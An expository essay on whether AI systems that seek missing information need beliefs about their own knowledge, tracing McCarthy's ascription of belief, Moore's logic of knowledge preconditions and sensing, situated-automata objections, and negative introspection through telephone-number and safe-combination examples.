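# Beliefs about beliefs in AI systems that look for the knowledge they lack

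## McCarthy's claim and the terms needed to test it

Beliefs about beliefs are beliefs about what someone believes or knows, such as the belief that a colleague thinks the meeting is on Tuesday or that one has forgotten a telephone number. They come up in artificial intelligence (AI) because a program often lacks a fact that its task requires, and must then search for the fact, ask for it or manage without it. An old question in the field is whether a program can do this without any beliefs about its own knowledge.

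In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, observed that the machines people had so far found useful "rarely have beliefs about beliefs". He added that programs "that reason about what knowledge they lack and where to get it" would need such beliefs. He gave no argument for this claim, and its two most important words, "beliefs" and "needed", can each be interpreted in more than one way.

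### Belief, from the thermostat upward

McCarthy required very little for ascribing a belief to a machine. He held that an observer may legitimately do so when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and that the ascription is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. The observer picks a language, perhaps a fragment of English, and specifies for each state *s* of the machine and each sentence *p* whether the machine believes *p* in state *s*. The machine itself need not store sentences. McCarthy wrote this assignment as *B*(*s*, *p*) and gave criteria for judging it. The beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences, change sensibly as observations and messages come in, and be as consistent as possible. They should also make the machine's behaviour look reasonable, in that it does what it believes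 will achieve its goals.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinion on whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it believes the room is too hot. He admitted that the example was partly meant to provoke, since anyone can understand a thermostat without this vocabulary. The vocabulary is slightly useful for describing thermostats as a class, because the three beliefs stay the same while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary.

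McCarthy defined introspection as coming to have beliefs about one's own mental state. In the glossary of mental terms in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he counted it as a simple form of introspection when a program checks whether it has some piece of information and asks for it if it does not. He thought the programs of his day did little interesting introspection because programmers did not yet know how to make a program look at itself in a useful way.

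The difference between the two machines is the difference between first-order and second-order belief. A first-order belief is about the world, such as that Mike's telephone number ends in 7. A second-order belief is about a belief or about knowledge, one's own or another's, such as that one does not know Mike's number. A belief about oneself can still be first-order. When the upstairs of McCarthy's own house overheated, the controller had tried to shut off the hot water but could not, because a valve was stuck. He imagined a better system that would know whether its actions had succeeded. That belief would be about the system itself, but it would be first-order because a valve is as much a part of the world as the room is. An operating system that computes a checksum (a number derived from its own code) to verify that no fault has altered the code also has a first-order belief about itself,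 although the glossary lists this too under introspection.

Second-order beliefs can also be about other people's beliefs. In a companion memo, *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, McCarthy (1979) wrote the proposition that Joe knows whether Pat knows Mike's number as Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)). Joe's knowledge is second-order because it is about whether Pat knows something.

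McCarthy called his account of belief a "second order structural definition". He was using "second order" in the logical sense, where a second-order predicate is one that applies to other predicates, and not to refer to beliefs about beliefs. His definition is a predicate β(*W*, *M*, *B*), which holds when *B* is a good way of assigning beliefs to machine *M* in world *W*. An assignment is good if it fits our ideas of what *M* would believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. The thermostat meets this definition even though none of its beliefs are about beliefs.

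### When a second-order belief earns its place

If beliefs can be ascribed this easily, one could also ascribe second-order beliefs to the thermostat, and the claim would become trivial. McCarthy guards against this with a criterion of economy, which also keeps us from ascribing beliefs to stones. An observer should ascribe as few beliefs as will account for the machine's behaviour and internal state changes, and those beliefs should change as little as possible. Formally, if assignment *B*2 contains every belief in *B*1 and at least one more, and *B*1 accounts for all the outputs and state changes that *B*2 does, then *B*1 is the better assignment.

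It also provides a test. Let *B*2 contain the belief "I do not know Mike's number", and let *B*1 be the same assignment with that belief removed. If *B*1 explains everything that *B*2 explains, the machine has no such belief. The test is strict because McCarthy counted an individual belief as the machine's own only if every reasonably good assignment includes it, so one such assignment without the belief is enough to rule it out.

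The test gives an awkward result when applied to McCarthy's own example of introspection. Suppose a program has a table of names and numbers and follows one rule, which is to dial a person's number if the table has it and otherwise ask the user. The program asks for Mike's number. An observer could say that it believes it does not know the number. A simpler explanation is that it has no belief about what the number is, and that this lack triggers the question. Lacking a belief is not the same as believing that one lacks it, so by the criterion of economy the program has no second-order belief, although it does introspect by the glossary's definition.

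The phrase "internal state changes" suggests a solution. Suppose the program records that Mike's number is missing, mentions this when someone asks how the job is going, puts off the call until Mike's office opens, and deletes the record when the number arrives. The record represents the gap and affects several different pieces of behaviour. An observer who leaves out the second-order belief has to explain each of them separately, so including it makes the explanation simpler. McCarthy made a similar distinction about logic. Many programs of his time could use the rule that derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", but he thought they did not believe the rule, because they could not reason about their own ability to use it.

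Another of McCarthy's criteria supports the opposite conclusion. If a machine outputs sentences that read as assertions, he wanted those assertions to be among its beliefs, unless the observer also ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. A program that prints "I don't know" would then seem to believe that it does not know, even if it simply prints those words whenever a look-up fails. McCarthy gave no rule for weighing the criteria against each other and thought they should stay rather vague, so the test will not settle every case. It does show that we should look for a state inside the system that tracks the gap in its knowledge, and for behaviour, beyond a stock phrase, that depends on that state.

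### Telephoning Mike

McCarthy used an ordinary task, telephoning someone, to show why programs need facts about knowledge. A program making the call must work out who knows the number and, more generally, which actions will obtain the knowledge it needs. It must often also determine that it or someone else does not know something.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to telephone Mike, but the assistant does not have his number. The missing number is a knowledge gap, something a system needs to know for its task but does not. Searching a directory or asking the user would be an information-seeking action, one that a system takes to close such a gap. The assistant must notice that it lacks the number, judge whether the number can be found, choose a source, and recognise when it has the answer.

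Noticing and recognising are harder than checking for an entry. In McCarthy's unfinished draft *Knowledge of Telephone Numbers* (1976), a person knows Mike's number if and only if the value they give to the phrase "Mike's telephone number" equals its real value. An assistant that holds Mike's old number therefore has an entry but does not know his current number. The draft also separates knowing a number from dialling it successfully. If Pat dials Mike's number believing it is somebody else's, Pat will still reach Mike, because the telephone network responds only to the digits. A completed call therefore does not prove that the caller knew the number.

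Nearly three decades later, Kandefer and Shapiro (2007), in *Knowledge Acquisition by an Intelligent Acting Agent*, built a program for the task, with a simulated telephone and two text files as directories. They knew of no earlier published solution. The program dials when told to call Mike, whose number it has. When asked for the number of Stu, a professor, it answers "I don't know", but when told to call him, it searches the campus database, finds the number and dials. When told to call Albert, who is neither a student nor a professor, it tries the public phonebook without success, then asks the user.

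The mechanism is close to the table with one rule. The program tries to infer a number for the person from its stored beliefs. It dials if it succeeds, and otherwise it runs a look-up procedure, marks the source as searched and tries the same inference again, so it recognises the answer by repeating the first check. Kandefer and Shapiro called this check introspection, but their published plans never add the proposition that the program does not know Stu's number. The plans do add beliefs about which sources the program has searched and whether it has consulted the user. The program also has general beliefs about which directory contains whose number. These come nearer to second-order belief, because McCarthy was willing to treat the information in books as a passive form of knowledge, alongside the knowledge a trip planner must ascribe to travel agents.

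Today the assistant would probably be a language model, a large neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Whatever the model retains from its training text is stored in these weights, not in a table where an entry could be missing. When someone gives the model a prompt, the network computes further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The activations depend on the prompt, while the weights stay fixed. The result is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model can also call tools. When it writes a request in an agreed format, the software around it runs the search or opens the address book and adds the result to the text. Mike's number could therefore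 be in the weights, in the conversation so far or in a file that a tool can reach. If it is in none of them, the model will still assign probabilities to digits, and it can produce a wrong number as fluently as a right one.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examines whether it is reasonable to speak of belief in such a system, using what is in effect a modern version of the 1979 approach. Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three settings, which were screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether they could infer a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and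 use it to predict the rest. For highly capable models the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second number brought no detectable improvement, so Smolin and Wilder kept the simpler description, much as the criterion of economy would recommend.

They also found that the belief depends on both the model's weights and the reasoning it has already written. In the two models they examined for this, that reasoning accounted for roughly half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case. In the telephone example, whether the assistant knows Mike's number therefore depends on the particular text as well as the model, and the answer can change in the middle of a conversation.

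This is good evidence that first-order belief is a workable notion for the strongest models, but it does not extend to second-order belief. The unknowns were all facts about patients, players and experiments, and the decisions were single-shot, so no model could seek information before answering. Smolin and Wilder also examined only outputs, while McCarthy's test includes changes inside the machine, and a case for second-order belief may have to rest on those changes.

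### What "needed" could mean

On a strict reading of the 1979 claim, any system needs second-order beliefs to do the telephone assistant's task. On a conditional reading, systems that reason explicitly about gaps in their knowledge must have second-order beliefs, but other systems might do the task without them. On a modest reading, such beliefs only help, for example by making a system more efficient or less likely to dial a wrong number.

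McCarthy's wording favours the conditional reading, since he wrote of programs that *reason* about what they lack. On that reading, his claim is close to true by definition, because a program that reasons from the premise that it does not know Mike's number already has a belief about its own knowledge. The interesting questions that remain are how a program could arrive at such a premise and whether an assistant needs to reason this way.

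McCarthy seems to have been drawn to a stronger claim. In a thought experiment, he imagined robots living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He claimed, while conceding that he had no idea how to prove it, that a robot competing or cooperating with other robots there would need programs that ascribe beliefs and purposes to them. He concluded that much of human mental structure is not an accident of evolution, and that any successful problem solver must either be designed with it or evolve it. This is the strict reading, applied to others' beliefs rather than one's own.

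A single working system without second-order beliefs would refute the strict reading. Kandefer and Shapiro's program arguably meets half of that description, because it detects the gap in its knowledge without representing it but relies on stored beliefs about what the directories contain. Such a system would not count against the conditional reading. Testing the modest reading requires measuring how often a system asks when it should and how often it gets the answer right, both with and without a representation of the gap.

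There are four competing views of how a system can look for knowledge it lacks. On the explicit-representation view, a system that plans to acquire knowledge must represent what it knows and does not know. A second view holds that uncertainty about the world is enough. An assistant that assigns probabilities to many possible values of Mike's number can calculate that looking it up is worthwhile, without representing its own mind. A third view, which draws on the idea of basic questioning, treats asking as an attitude directed at the world, so a creature or machine can wonder what Mike's number is without believing that it does not know. On the trained-habit view, a system can learn from examples and rewards to search in situations where searching has helped before, without representing its ignorance.

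## The case that a planner must represent its own knowledge

Robert Moore, a computer scientist at SRI International, a California research institute, gave the fullest argument that a planner must represent its own knowledge. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1977), he combined a logic of knowledge with a logic of action. His doctoral thesis, which SRI published under the same title in 1980, develops the combination in detail. He began from a fault in the planning programs of the 1970s.

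### Why a planner that ignores knowledge can open any safe

A planning program takes a description of the current situation, a goal and a set of actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. STRIPS, an influential planner from 1971, described each action with a list of preconditions, a list of facts that might stop being true (deletions) and a list of facts that would become true (additions). For pushing a box, the preconditions and deletions were both that the robot and the box are at the starting place, and the additions were that they are at the destination. None of these lists covered what the robot knew. The designers assumed that the program already knew everything relevant, and often had it treat any statement it could not infer as false.

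Such programs infer that an agent can achieve a goal if the agent is physically able to perform an action that would bring it about. Some sequence of turns of the dial would open a locked safe, and anyone with working hands can make those turns, so the program concludes that anyone can open the safe. This is wrong for a person who does not know the combination, although that person could open the safe after reading the combination from a piece of paper.

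In *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (1985), Moore described two extra burdens on an agent with incomplete knowledge. Besides checking the physical conditions for its plan, it must check that it has the information the plan requires, and it must be able to work out how to get any information it lacks.

Moore thought the obvious fix, adding "the agent knows the combination" to the preconditions for dialling it, was too narrow. A designer would have to write separate conditions for telephoning (the agent knows the number) and for pushing a block to a place (the agent knows where the place is), and nothing would connect these conditions.

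Moore also rejected an earlier proposal by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who in 1969 were the first AI researchers to notice the problem. They introduced a term for a person's *idea* of the safe's combination. Anyone can dial their own idea of it, and the safe will open if that idea is correct. Moore objected that the program can still conclude that anyone can open the safe. If the combination is 11L-22R-33L, anyone who understands dials can dial 11L-22R-33L, and doing so opens the safe.

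### Knowing which action to take

Moore solved the problem by treating all these cases as one. A knowledge precondition is what an agent must know before it can carry out an action deliberately, and he argued that nearly all of them are cases of knowing which action to take. Someone may be certain that dialling the combination would open the safe and still not know what to do, because "dialling the combination" does not specify which way to turn the dial, or how far.

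*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) gives the example of a caller who knows that reaching Smith requires dialling Smith's number, but does not know whether that means dialling 221-1111, 221-1112 or something else. The caller knows the general procedure for dialling and lacks only the number to apply it to. For simple procedures like this, an agent knows which action to take if it knows the procedure and which objects to apply it to.

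The principle also covers actions that seem to require no knowledge. To put one block on another, an agent must know where both blocks are. Planners of the period moved toy blocks around a table, and no one asked whether the robot knew enough to move block A to point B. But a robot told to move "my favorite block back to its original position" could be as helpless as a person without a combination. Moore needed no special rule for this, because he could define the action as a series of hand movements to particular locations. He did not extend the account to skills, which he counted as physical preconditions. An expert on piano technique who has never practised lacks such a precondition and cannot play.

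### Possible worlds, and two ways of knowing about a combination

Moore used possible worlds to make "knowing which action" precise. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had applied this method to knowledge in the 1960s. A possible world is a way things might be. Suppose John knows that a safe is locked but does not know its combination. In every world compatible with what he knows, the safe is locked. The combination is 11L-22R-33L in some of these worlds and something else in others.

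An agent knows P if P is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. In Moore's notation, K(John, *w*0, *w*1) means that world *w*1 is compatible with everything John knows in world *w*0. So Know(John, P) is true in *w*0 if and only if P is true in every *w*1 for which K(John, *w*0, *w*1) holds.

Moore then placed two conditions on K. First, every world is compatible with what John knows in it, so he cannot know anything false. Second, if *w*1 is compatible with what he knows in *w*0, and *w*2 with what he knows in *w*1, then *w*2 is compatible with what he knows in *w*0. This implies that whatever John knows, he knows that he knows. Moore did not add negative introspection, the principle that people who do not know something know that they do not, because people who believe something false usually think they know it.

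The definition also implies that John knows every logical consequence of what he knows, which is too much to expect of any real person. In his thesis, Moore proposed treating this as a presumption that other evidence could overturn. In his 1985 paper, he adopted it as a simplification and compared it to the "frictionless case" in classical physics.

Moore had once recommended keeping a list of the sentences each agent knows, which might seem simpler, but he found that such lists do not handle ignorance well. If P is missing from John's list, it could mean either that John does not know P or that the program has no information about whether he does. Marking P as "undefined" on John's list removes that ambiguity, but it offers no way to record that John does not know whether *Bill* knows P.

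Possible worlds also separate two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Know(John, there is an *x* such that the combination is *x*)
- There is an *x* such that Know(John, the combination is *x*)

John knows that the safe has a combination if it has one in every world compatible with what he knows, even if the combination differs from world to world. Anyone who understands safes knows this much. John knows what the combination is only if it is the same in all those worlds, and he needs this knowledge to open the safe. Moore's general idea was that knowing what something is means having narrowed the possibilities down to one.

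A true description may not be enough for an agent to act on. If John knows only that Bill and Mary have the same telephone number, he does not know Bill's number, because the shared number can vary from one possible world to another. He needs a name that refers to the same thing in every world, such as the digits 321-1234. An agent that combines such a name with a procedure it already knows can carry out the result, much as a computer can run a program.

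Moore could now define ability. John can achieve a goal by a simple action if he knows which action it is and knows that performing it will achieve the goal. If John does not know the combination, he fails this test when the plan is "dial the combination", because he does not know which action that describes. He also fails when the plan is "dial 11L-22R-33L", because he does not know that this would open the safe. McCarthy and Hayes's proposal had missed the second failure.

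### The litmus test

The second task was to work out how to get missing information. Litmus paper, for example, turns red in acid and blue in an alkaline solution. A person who dips it in a solution can't see the acidity, but can infer it from the colour. A STRIPS-style description could add "the agent knows whether the solution is acid" to the effects of dipping the paper. Moore objected that the designer would then be specifying which actions are tests, when the program should be able to work this out for itself.

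He listed six things that a program must be able to represent in order to reason about tests and use what it learns. In the litmus case they are:

1. The agent knows that the paper will be red after the test if and only if the solution is acid now.
2. After the test, the agent knows that it has just carried out the test.
3. After the test, the agent knows whether the paper is red.
4. If the first three hold, then after the test the agent will know whether the solution was acid.
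5. If an agent knows that an action would achieve a goal, and knows which action it is, then it can achieve the goal.
6. An agent that knows a general procedure knows which action a particular use of it is, provided it knows which objects are involved.

Facts 1 to 3 describe this test, while the others are general. Moore wanted to derive fact 4 from the nature of knowledge, because a designer who wrote it down would only be restating what a test is.

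For the derivation he used the same worlds to describe knowledge and action. A world is a momentary situation, and an action leads from one situation to another. Suppose the solution is acid but the agent does not know this. In some of the worlds compatible with what the agent knows, the solution is acid, and in others it is alkaline. The agent now carries out the test.

The worlds compatible with the agent's new knowledge must all be results of the test (fact 2), so the agent can discard any in which it did something else. The paper is red in every result that began with an acid solution and blue in every result that began with an alkaline one (fact 1). The paper is actually red, and the agent knows this (fact 3), so it can also discard the worlds with blue paper. The solution was acid in every remaining world, so the agent knows that it was acid, by the definition of knowledge. To know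 that the solution is *still* acid, the agent must also know that dipping the paper does not change the acidity.

Each of the three facts is necessary. A person who walks into the room and sees red paper on the table lacks fact 2, since the paper may have touched something else. A person who watches the paper change colour but has never heard of litmus lacks fact 1.

A planner has to go through this reasoning before the test, when it does not know which colour will appear. If the solution is alkaline, the agent will, by the same argument, end up knowing that it was alkaline. In every world compatible with its present knowledge, the agent will know one or the other after the test. So the planner already knows that it *will* know whether the solution was acid. This is a second-order belief about knowledge the planner does not yet have. Moore compared an agent's future self to another agent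 whose knowledge the first must reason about.

The method also works without an instrument made for testing. An agent can test a guessed combination by dialling it and seeing whether the safe opens. Moore showed that if John dials the right combination, he will then know that it is the right one.

### Read the paper, then dial

The same method produces a two-step plan. John is beside the safe and a piece of paper. He knows that the only thing written on the paper is the safe's combination. He can read, but he has not yet read the paper.

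If John had to know every action before starting, he could not adopt the plan "read the paper, then dial the combination", because he does not yet know which turns to make. Moore therefore loosened the definition of ability for sequences of actions. John can achieve a goal by doing one action and then another if he knows what the first action is and knows that, after doing it, he will be able to achieve the goal by doing the second.

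John knows which action reading the paper is, because he can read and knows which paper to pick up. In every world compatible with what he knows, some combination is written on the paper, say 11L-22R-33L. After he reads it, the only worlds still compatible with his knowledge are those in which the paper says 11L-22R-33L. The safe has that combination in all of them, because he already knew that the paper carries the safe's combination. He now knows which combination is the right one, so he knows which action dialling it is.

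He must also know that dialling will work, and it will work only if he is beside the safe. He knows that he is beside it now, knows that he knows this, and knows that reading will not move him. He can therefore predict that after reading he will still know he is beside the safe, which gives him everything he needs to open it.

The combination in the example was arbitrary, so the result holds whichever combination is written on the paper. John can therefore know, before he knows any of the digits, that he can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. This prediction depends on what he believes about the paper. If the combination were on the paper but he thought the paper was a shopping list, he would have no reason to choose this plan.

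Moore's method checks whether a given plan would work, but it does not search for plans. He had not implemented the system either; he worked through its deductions by hand.

### Sensing as an ordinary action

In 1993, Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque rebuilt the theory in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing change that McCarthy had introduced thirty years earlier. The term do(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that results from performing action *a* in situation *s*. Facts that can change, such as whether a door is open, are called fluents. *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories* (Petrick and Levesque, 2002) explains that Scherl and Levesque treated the relation K as another fluent and gave a single rule for how actions change it.

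Under this rule, a situation is compatible with what the agent knows after action *a* if it results from doing *a* in some situation that was compatible beforehand. If *a* is a sensing action, one that reveals whether some fact is true, there is a further requirement. The earlier situation must agree with the actual one about that fact. For an action that senses whether φ is true, the rule is:

K(*s*″, do(*a*, *s*)) if and only if, for some *s*′, *s*″ = do(*a*, *s*′), K(*s*′, *s*), and φ has the same truth value in *s*′ as in *s*.

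For an ordinary action, such as moving a block, the last condition is absent. The agent learns only that it has moved the block and whatever it can infer from that. Looking into a box and pushing the box now have the same kind of description. This treatment also extends an existing solution of the frame problem, the problem of stating efficiently what an action leaves unchanged, from physical facts to knowledge.

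Reasoning with possible worlds takes a lot of computation, because a problem with *n* true-or-false facts can have 2 to the power *n* worlds to check. Twenty facts can give more than a million. Petrick and Levesque noted that planners with sensing actions had mostly avoided this computation by extending STRIPS or by handling knowledge in some special way in the program. This often made it hard to tell how these systems related to any general theory of knowledge.

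Robert Demolombe and Maria del Pilar Pozos Parra proposed a method that needs less computation in 2000. For each fact F, the agent keeps two records, one for "F is known to be true" and one for "F is known to be false". Sensing F switches on the appropriate record. If neither is on, the agent does not know whether F is true. Updating these records is no harder than updating ordinary facts. Petrick and Levesque proved that, under certain restrictions, the records match the possible-worlds account of which individual facts the agent knows after any sequence of actions.

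However, the two records cannot express that the agent knows one of two doors is unlocked without knowing which. They also cannot express the litmus rule, which connects two facts without establishing whether either is true. A designer using only such records would probably have to write the result of the litmus test into the description of the action, which Moore had hoped to avoid. These planners are still consistent with the view that a planner must represent its knowledge, because they replace possible worlds with an explicit record of what the agent knows.

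### Knowledge without a representation of it

A more serious objection is that a machine may have all the knowledge it needs without representing any of it. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985), Stanley Rosenschein criticised the usual assumption that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing it or can derive one from stored sentences. His alternative, the situated-automata approach, defines knowledge by how the machine's states relate to the state of its environment. Roughly, a machine in a certain state knows that a door is open if the door is always open when the machine is in that state. The person analysing the machine uses a logic of knowledge to describe it, but the machine itself may not use that logic.

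Rosenschein and Kaelbling turned this into a way to build agents. The designer describes the agent in a logic of knowledge, and a compiler converts the description into a digital machine that contains no symbolic expressions. The machine does no logical reasoning while it runs, and the designer can prove that it will respond within a fixed time.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proved a general result that supports the objection. His knowledge of preconditions principle states that if a fact is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then *knowing* that fact is also a necessary condition. Suppose a bank designs its cash machines to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. A machine loses its connection to the bank and refuses to pay Alice, who has plenty. The bank's rule was about her balance, not about knowledge, but a machine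 that cannot check the balance can follow the rule only by refusing.

In the proof, Moses defined an agent as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the agent has the same local state, meaning the same information available to it. He assumed that this state determines whether the agent performs the action. Suppose that the cash machine pays Alice without knowing that she has enough money. Then there is a possible situation in which the machine's local state is the same but her balance is too low. Since its state is the same, it pays her there too, which contradicts the starting assumption that having enough money is a necessary condition for payment.

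The machine needs no notion of knowledge for any of this. Moses applied the principle to a jellyfish that never stings itself, and his definition allows a light switch to know that the lamp is off. In another example, four computers in a row each hold a number, and the leftmost must print the largest. Starting from the right, each passes along the larger of its own number and the one it received. If the leftmost computer holds 75 and receives 100, it knows that the largest number is 100. Under a different rule for passing numbers, receiving 100 might not be enough for it to know that. The leftmost computer's program could be ten lines long and never consider other possibilities, because its designer has already considered them.

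This result strengthens Moore's claim that deliberate action has knowledge preconditions. If an action depends only on the agent's local state, the agent must know that any necessary condition for the action holds. But the result also shows that an agent can meet such a precondition without representing that it does. A machine built to dial only the right combination would know the combination in Moses's sense, even if the numbers were cut into a metal wheel.

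With this kind of knowledge, second-order knowledge follows automatically. If the switch's state guarantees that the lamp is off, it also guarantees that the switch knows the lamp is off. That extra belief isn't needed to explain what the switch does, so McCarthy's criterion of economy gives no reason to ascribe it. Moses added a requirement that comes closer to self-knowledge. A designer must make the necessary information available to the agent and also ensure that the agent *detects* that it has this information. For the leftmost computer, though, detecting this may only mean checking whether a message has arrived.

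### Predicting what one will know

The objection shows that a system can look for information without representing its own knowledge. It is strongest when designers can foresee the task, because they can decide in advance which observations matter and build a machine that makes them. Kandefer and Shapiro's telephone program is a mild example, because it follows a look-up procedure that its programmers wrote.

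An agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no such procedure. For example, a planner might have to open a safe it has never seen. An envelope marked "combination" is on the desk, a colleague set the lock last year, and a maintenance log might mention the combination. Opening the envelope, asking the colleague or reading the log would not unlock the safe, so each is useful only for what the planner would know afterwards. To choose between these actions, the planner must predict whether each would give it a combination that it knows is correct.

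With Moore's method, a designer only has to specify how litmus paper behaves, and the planner can infer that the paper is a way to test acidity. The same general principles apply to the envelope and the log.

A designer could reasonably try to build all these predictions in advance into a machine with a few sensors and a fixed job, as the situated-automata approach would suggest. This becomes much harder when the agent meets new sources of information and has to combine them, because the designer would need to anticipate every combination. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for flexible planners and weak for simple devices such as cash machines.

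Moore did not rule out the possibility that even a flexible planner might manage without representing its own knowledge. A planner could consider every combination the safe might have and find that "read the paper, then dial what it says" opens the safe in every case. It would reject "dial the combination" because no single sequence of turns works in every case and it has observed nothing that would let it choose among them. Such a planner must keep track of which possibilities its observations will let it tell apart, but it doesn't need to represent the statement "I will know the combination". If it also assigned probabilities to the possibilities, it could calculate the value of information, which is how much better it can expect to do by learning something before it acts. One can describe this process as reasoning about the planner's future knowledge or as reasoning about an uncertain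 world, and Moore's examples do not show that the first description is the right one.

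## How a program can conclude that it does not know something

Before a planner looks for a safe's combination, it should establish that it does not already know it. Moore's examples took the agent's ignorance as given, but a program that reasons usually finds ignorance harder to establish than knowledge. It can show that it knows Mike's number by finding the number among its beliefs or deriving it from them, but if it fails to derive the number in a minute, a longer search might still succeed.

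A program that only looks up numbers in a table can conclude that it does not know Mike's number if it reaches the end of the table without finding him. This is harder for a program that draws inferences, because it may be able to work out a number that it has no entry for. For example, it may believe that Mike shares a line with Lisa, that Lisa's number is one higher than the front desk's, and that the front desk's number is 321-1234. It can then derive Mike's number, 321-1235, in two steps. Another derivation might take thousands of steps, and the program has no way to tell in advance how many to try.

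### Why a failed derivation proves so little

This problem has an exact version in first-order logic, a standard formal language that can refer to objects and make claims about all or some of them. (The name is unrelated to first-order belief.) In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can determine, for every sentence of this language, whether it follows from given premises. If a sentence does follow, a systematic search will eventually find a derivation. If it does not, the search may run forever, and no other procedure can be relied on to stop and answer "no" in every such case.

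*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995), a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, lists things that a robot should be able to observe about itself, including whether it knows a certain person's telephone number. If the robot knows the number or has a way of getting it, McCarthy expected simple deduction to reveal this. To conclude that it lacks the number and cannot work it out, the robot needs a way around Gödel's theorem.

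Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so if the robot's beliefs contradict each other, every possible number for Mike follows from them. To prove that some sentence does *not* follow, the robot would therefore have to prove that its beliefs are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

McCarthy proposed settling for a conditional conclusion, using a method that Gödel had introduced for a problem in set theory. The robot assumes that its beliefs are consistent and proves that, if they are, a certain sentence does not follow from them. Suppose the robot's only belief about Mike's number is that it has seven digits. If its beliefs are consistent, they are all true in some possible world, where Mike's number is, say, 555-0147. They would still all be true if his number were 555-0148 and everything else stayed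 the same, so they do not determine which number is Mike's. The robot reaches this conclusion without searching through derivations.

*Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy 1995) explains why such conclusions would be useful to a robot. The robot will often have to conclude that it cannot decide a question from what is in its memory and must therefore seek information outside. This adds a step that was missing from McCarthy's 1979 claim. The second-order belief that matters is closer to "further thought will not produce the number" than to "I have not found the number", because it gives the robot a reason to stop thinking and look in a directory.

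### Negative introspection as a demand on a program

Many logics of knowledge avoid the problem by assuming it away. They include negative introspection as an axiom. If K*p* means that the agent knows *p*, the axiom is:

if not K*p*, then K not K*p*.

One principle about knowledge is that an agent knows about every gap in its knowledge. The corresponding principle for belief is that if an agent does not believe *p*, it believes that it does not believe *p*. *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief* (Reichgelt, 1989) reported that a consensus had formed around a logic of belief that includes this second principle.

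In tutorial notes from the 1990s, *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, Davis and Morgenstern noted that the axiom is reasonable for a program whose beliefs are all true and which uses propositional logic, where whole sentences are combined using words such as "and", "or" and "not". Such a program can always find out in principle whether a sentence follows from its beliefs. In a richer language, it may be unable to derive *p* and also unable to establish that it will never derive *p*, so it does not know *p* and does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

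False beliefs cause a different failure, which led Moore to leave this axiom out of his theory of action. A person who firmly believes that the world is flat does not know that it is flat, but will not discover this by introspection. An assistant that holds Mike's old number is in the same position. Moore concluded more generally that agents can reflect directly on what they do not *believe*, but not on what they do not *know*. Inspecting a belief cannot show whether it is true, because that depends on the world. So a program that looks inward can at best find the gaps where it has no belief, and it needs some outside check to find the gaps hidden by false beliefs.

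Even very simple devices satisfy the axiom if knowledge is defined by a device's state, as Rosenschein and Moses defined it. A thermometer in Davis and Morgenstern's notes reads 20 degrees and does not know whether it is raining outside. Because this is true whenever it reads 20, it also knows that it does not know. The thermometer does nothing to satisfy the axiom, which here only describes the device from outside. The axiom becomes harder to satisfy when a designer wants a program to produce the conclusion "I do not know this" and act on it. But in some models, an agent that violates the axiom can end up worse off for having received information.

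### The older brother

People draw conclusions about the world from their own ignorance. In *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, Moore (1985) explained why he believed he had no older brother. He thought he would know if he had one, and he knew of none. Nobody had told him that he had no older brother, and he had not worked it out from evidence. He called this autoepistemic reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's own knowledge or belief, and built a logic for it.

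The logic adds one symbol, L, to propositional logic. L*P* means "I believe *P*". If *B* stands for "I have an older brother", the argument runs:

1. If *B*, then L*B*. (If I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one.)
2. *B* is not among my beliefs and does not follow from them.
3. Therefore not L*B*.
4. Therefore not *B*.

The move from line 2 to line 3 is negative introspection for belief, one of three conditions that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proposed for an ideally rational agent's beliefs. The agent's beliefs include everything that follows from them by ordinary logic; whenever they include *P*, they include "I believe *P*"; and whenever they lack *P*, they include "I do not believe *P*". To exclude unsupported beliefs, Moore also required every belief to follow from the agent's starting premises together with true reports of what it does and does not believe.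 He proved that beliefs meeting this requirement are sound, meaning they are all true whenever the premises are true.

Moore's inference that he has no brother is therefore as safe as its first premise, that he would know if he had one. It would fail if his family had kept a brother secret. Moore contrasted this with a guess based on what is typical, in which most graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are eldest sons, he was a graduate, and so he was probably an eldest son. That conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true. An assistant with no telephone number for Mike lacks a premise like the one about the brother, because it has no reason to think it would have heard about every telephone. It can conclude that it has no belief about Mike's number, but not that he has no telephone.

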